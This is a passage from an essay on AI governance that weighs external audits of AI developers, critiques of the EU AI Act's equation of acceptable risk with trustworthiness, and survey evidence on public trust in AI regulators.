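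Power's criticism is a problem for Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to examine a company's governance and safety culture as well as its models. They have good reason to, since tests of one model can miss danger elsewhere in the company. But governance is also where an audit can most easily turn into a review of paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn against box-ticking, and at level 2 and above their auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests rather than only read about them.

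Gujarat's old audits were almost pure ritual. Auditors reported numbers that nobody believed, and the regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality. Yet in an experiment, the same auditors became much more accurate once someone checked their readings and the plants stopped paying them. Power was right about how audits can fail, but the experiment shows that they don't have to, at least where there is something definite to measure.

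#### Acceptable risk is not trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford objected that the European Union's AI law treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. A system that could seriously affect people's lives has to pass an assessment before it goes on the market, and for many such systems the provider may do the assessment itself. EU policy then presents the approved system as one that citizens can trust.

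Laux and his colleagues think experts' judgment that a risk is acceptable shouldn't be confused with citizens' trust, which also depends on things like which institution uses the system and how it has treated them before. They reviewed research on trust in public institutions that use AI and concluded that the EU was overselling what its law could do. People might distrust systems that deserve trust, or trust systems that don't, and passing the assessment would correct neither error.

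Their review concerned AI in the public sector, but the distinction also applies to developers. When Anthropic rates a model's risk as "low", it is judging how likely a disaster is and implying that this likelihood is tolerable. Slovic's work on perceived risk suggests that many people would want a say in whether it is tolerable. They might also want to know what Anthropic would do if the next rating were higher, which a risk rating does not show.

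Technical safety evidence is still relevant to whether a developer deserves trust. A developer that keeps releasing models with unacceptable risks does not deserve it, so a sound assessment can at least show that a company is untrustworthy.

### How much trust oversight needs

Sargent and colleagues argue that improving oversight while ignoring public opinion would not work, even if trustworthiness is what matters, because regulators need public support to do their job. If people want oversight but distrust the bodies that provide it, even a technically sound scheme may meet political resistance. Earlier research links trust in institutions to compliance with rules on new technologies. People may also ignore a distrusted regulator's warnings, and its reassurances may have little effect, as with the licensing staff's favourable evaluation of Yucca Mountain.

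Knowles and Richards add that an organisation that tries to earn trust has to become more trustworthy. That is true only where trust is hard to win without deserving it. The nuclear industry tried to win trust in Nevada with television advertisements, which did nothing to make the repository safer. The argument works better if auditors and journalists are likely to expose a company that only pretends to be trustworthy, so it depends on the kind of oversight Knowles and Richards hope to build.

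These arguments also support trust in overseers much more than trust in developers. A regulator needs people to believe its findings and support its budget, but it can do its job well while the public remains suspicious of the companies. That suspicion may even be an asset, as Schmid thought it could be, if it gives politicians a reason to keep the regulator strong.

Trust in developers could still help in an emergency, when a company might have to tell millions of users to stop using a product immediately. But people can follow such a warning without much faith in the company's motives, because companies rarely warn customers away from their own products without good reason.

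The United States has no obvious candidate for a trusted overseer of AI. When Just Capital asked 1,000 American adults in August 2026 who should monitor AI safety, only 23 per cent chose the most popular answer, a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A coalition of AI companies got 18 per cent, an international board of industry experts 13 per cent, and 20 per cent were not sure. The survey did not use a random sample, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the RAND survey also found no clear favourite.

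In the same survey, 72 per cent supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55 per cent said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. People are not very good at predicting what would change their minds, but more of them may trust evaluation results if a company or regulator has visibly delayed a product to wait for those results. A new regulator would start with little trust, and it could begin to earn some by publicising the models it delayed as prominently as those it approved.
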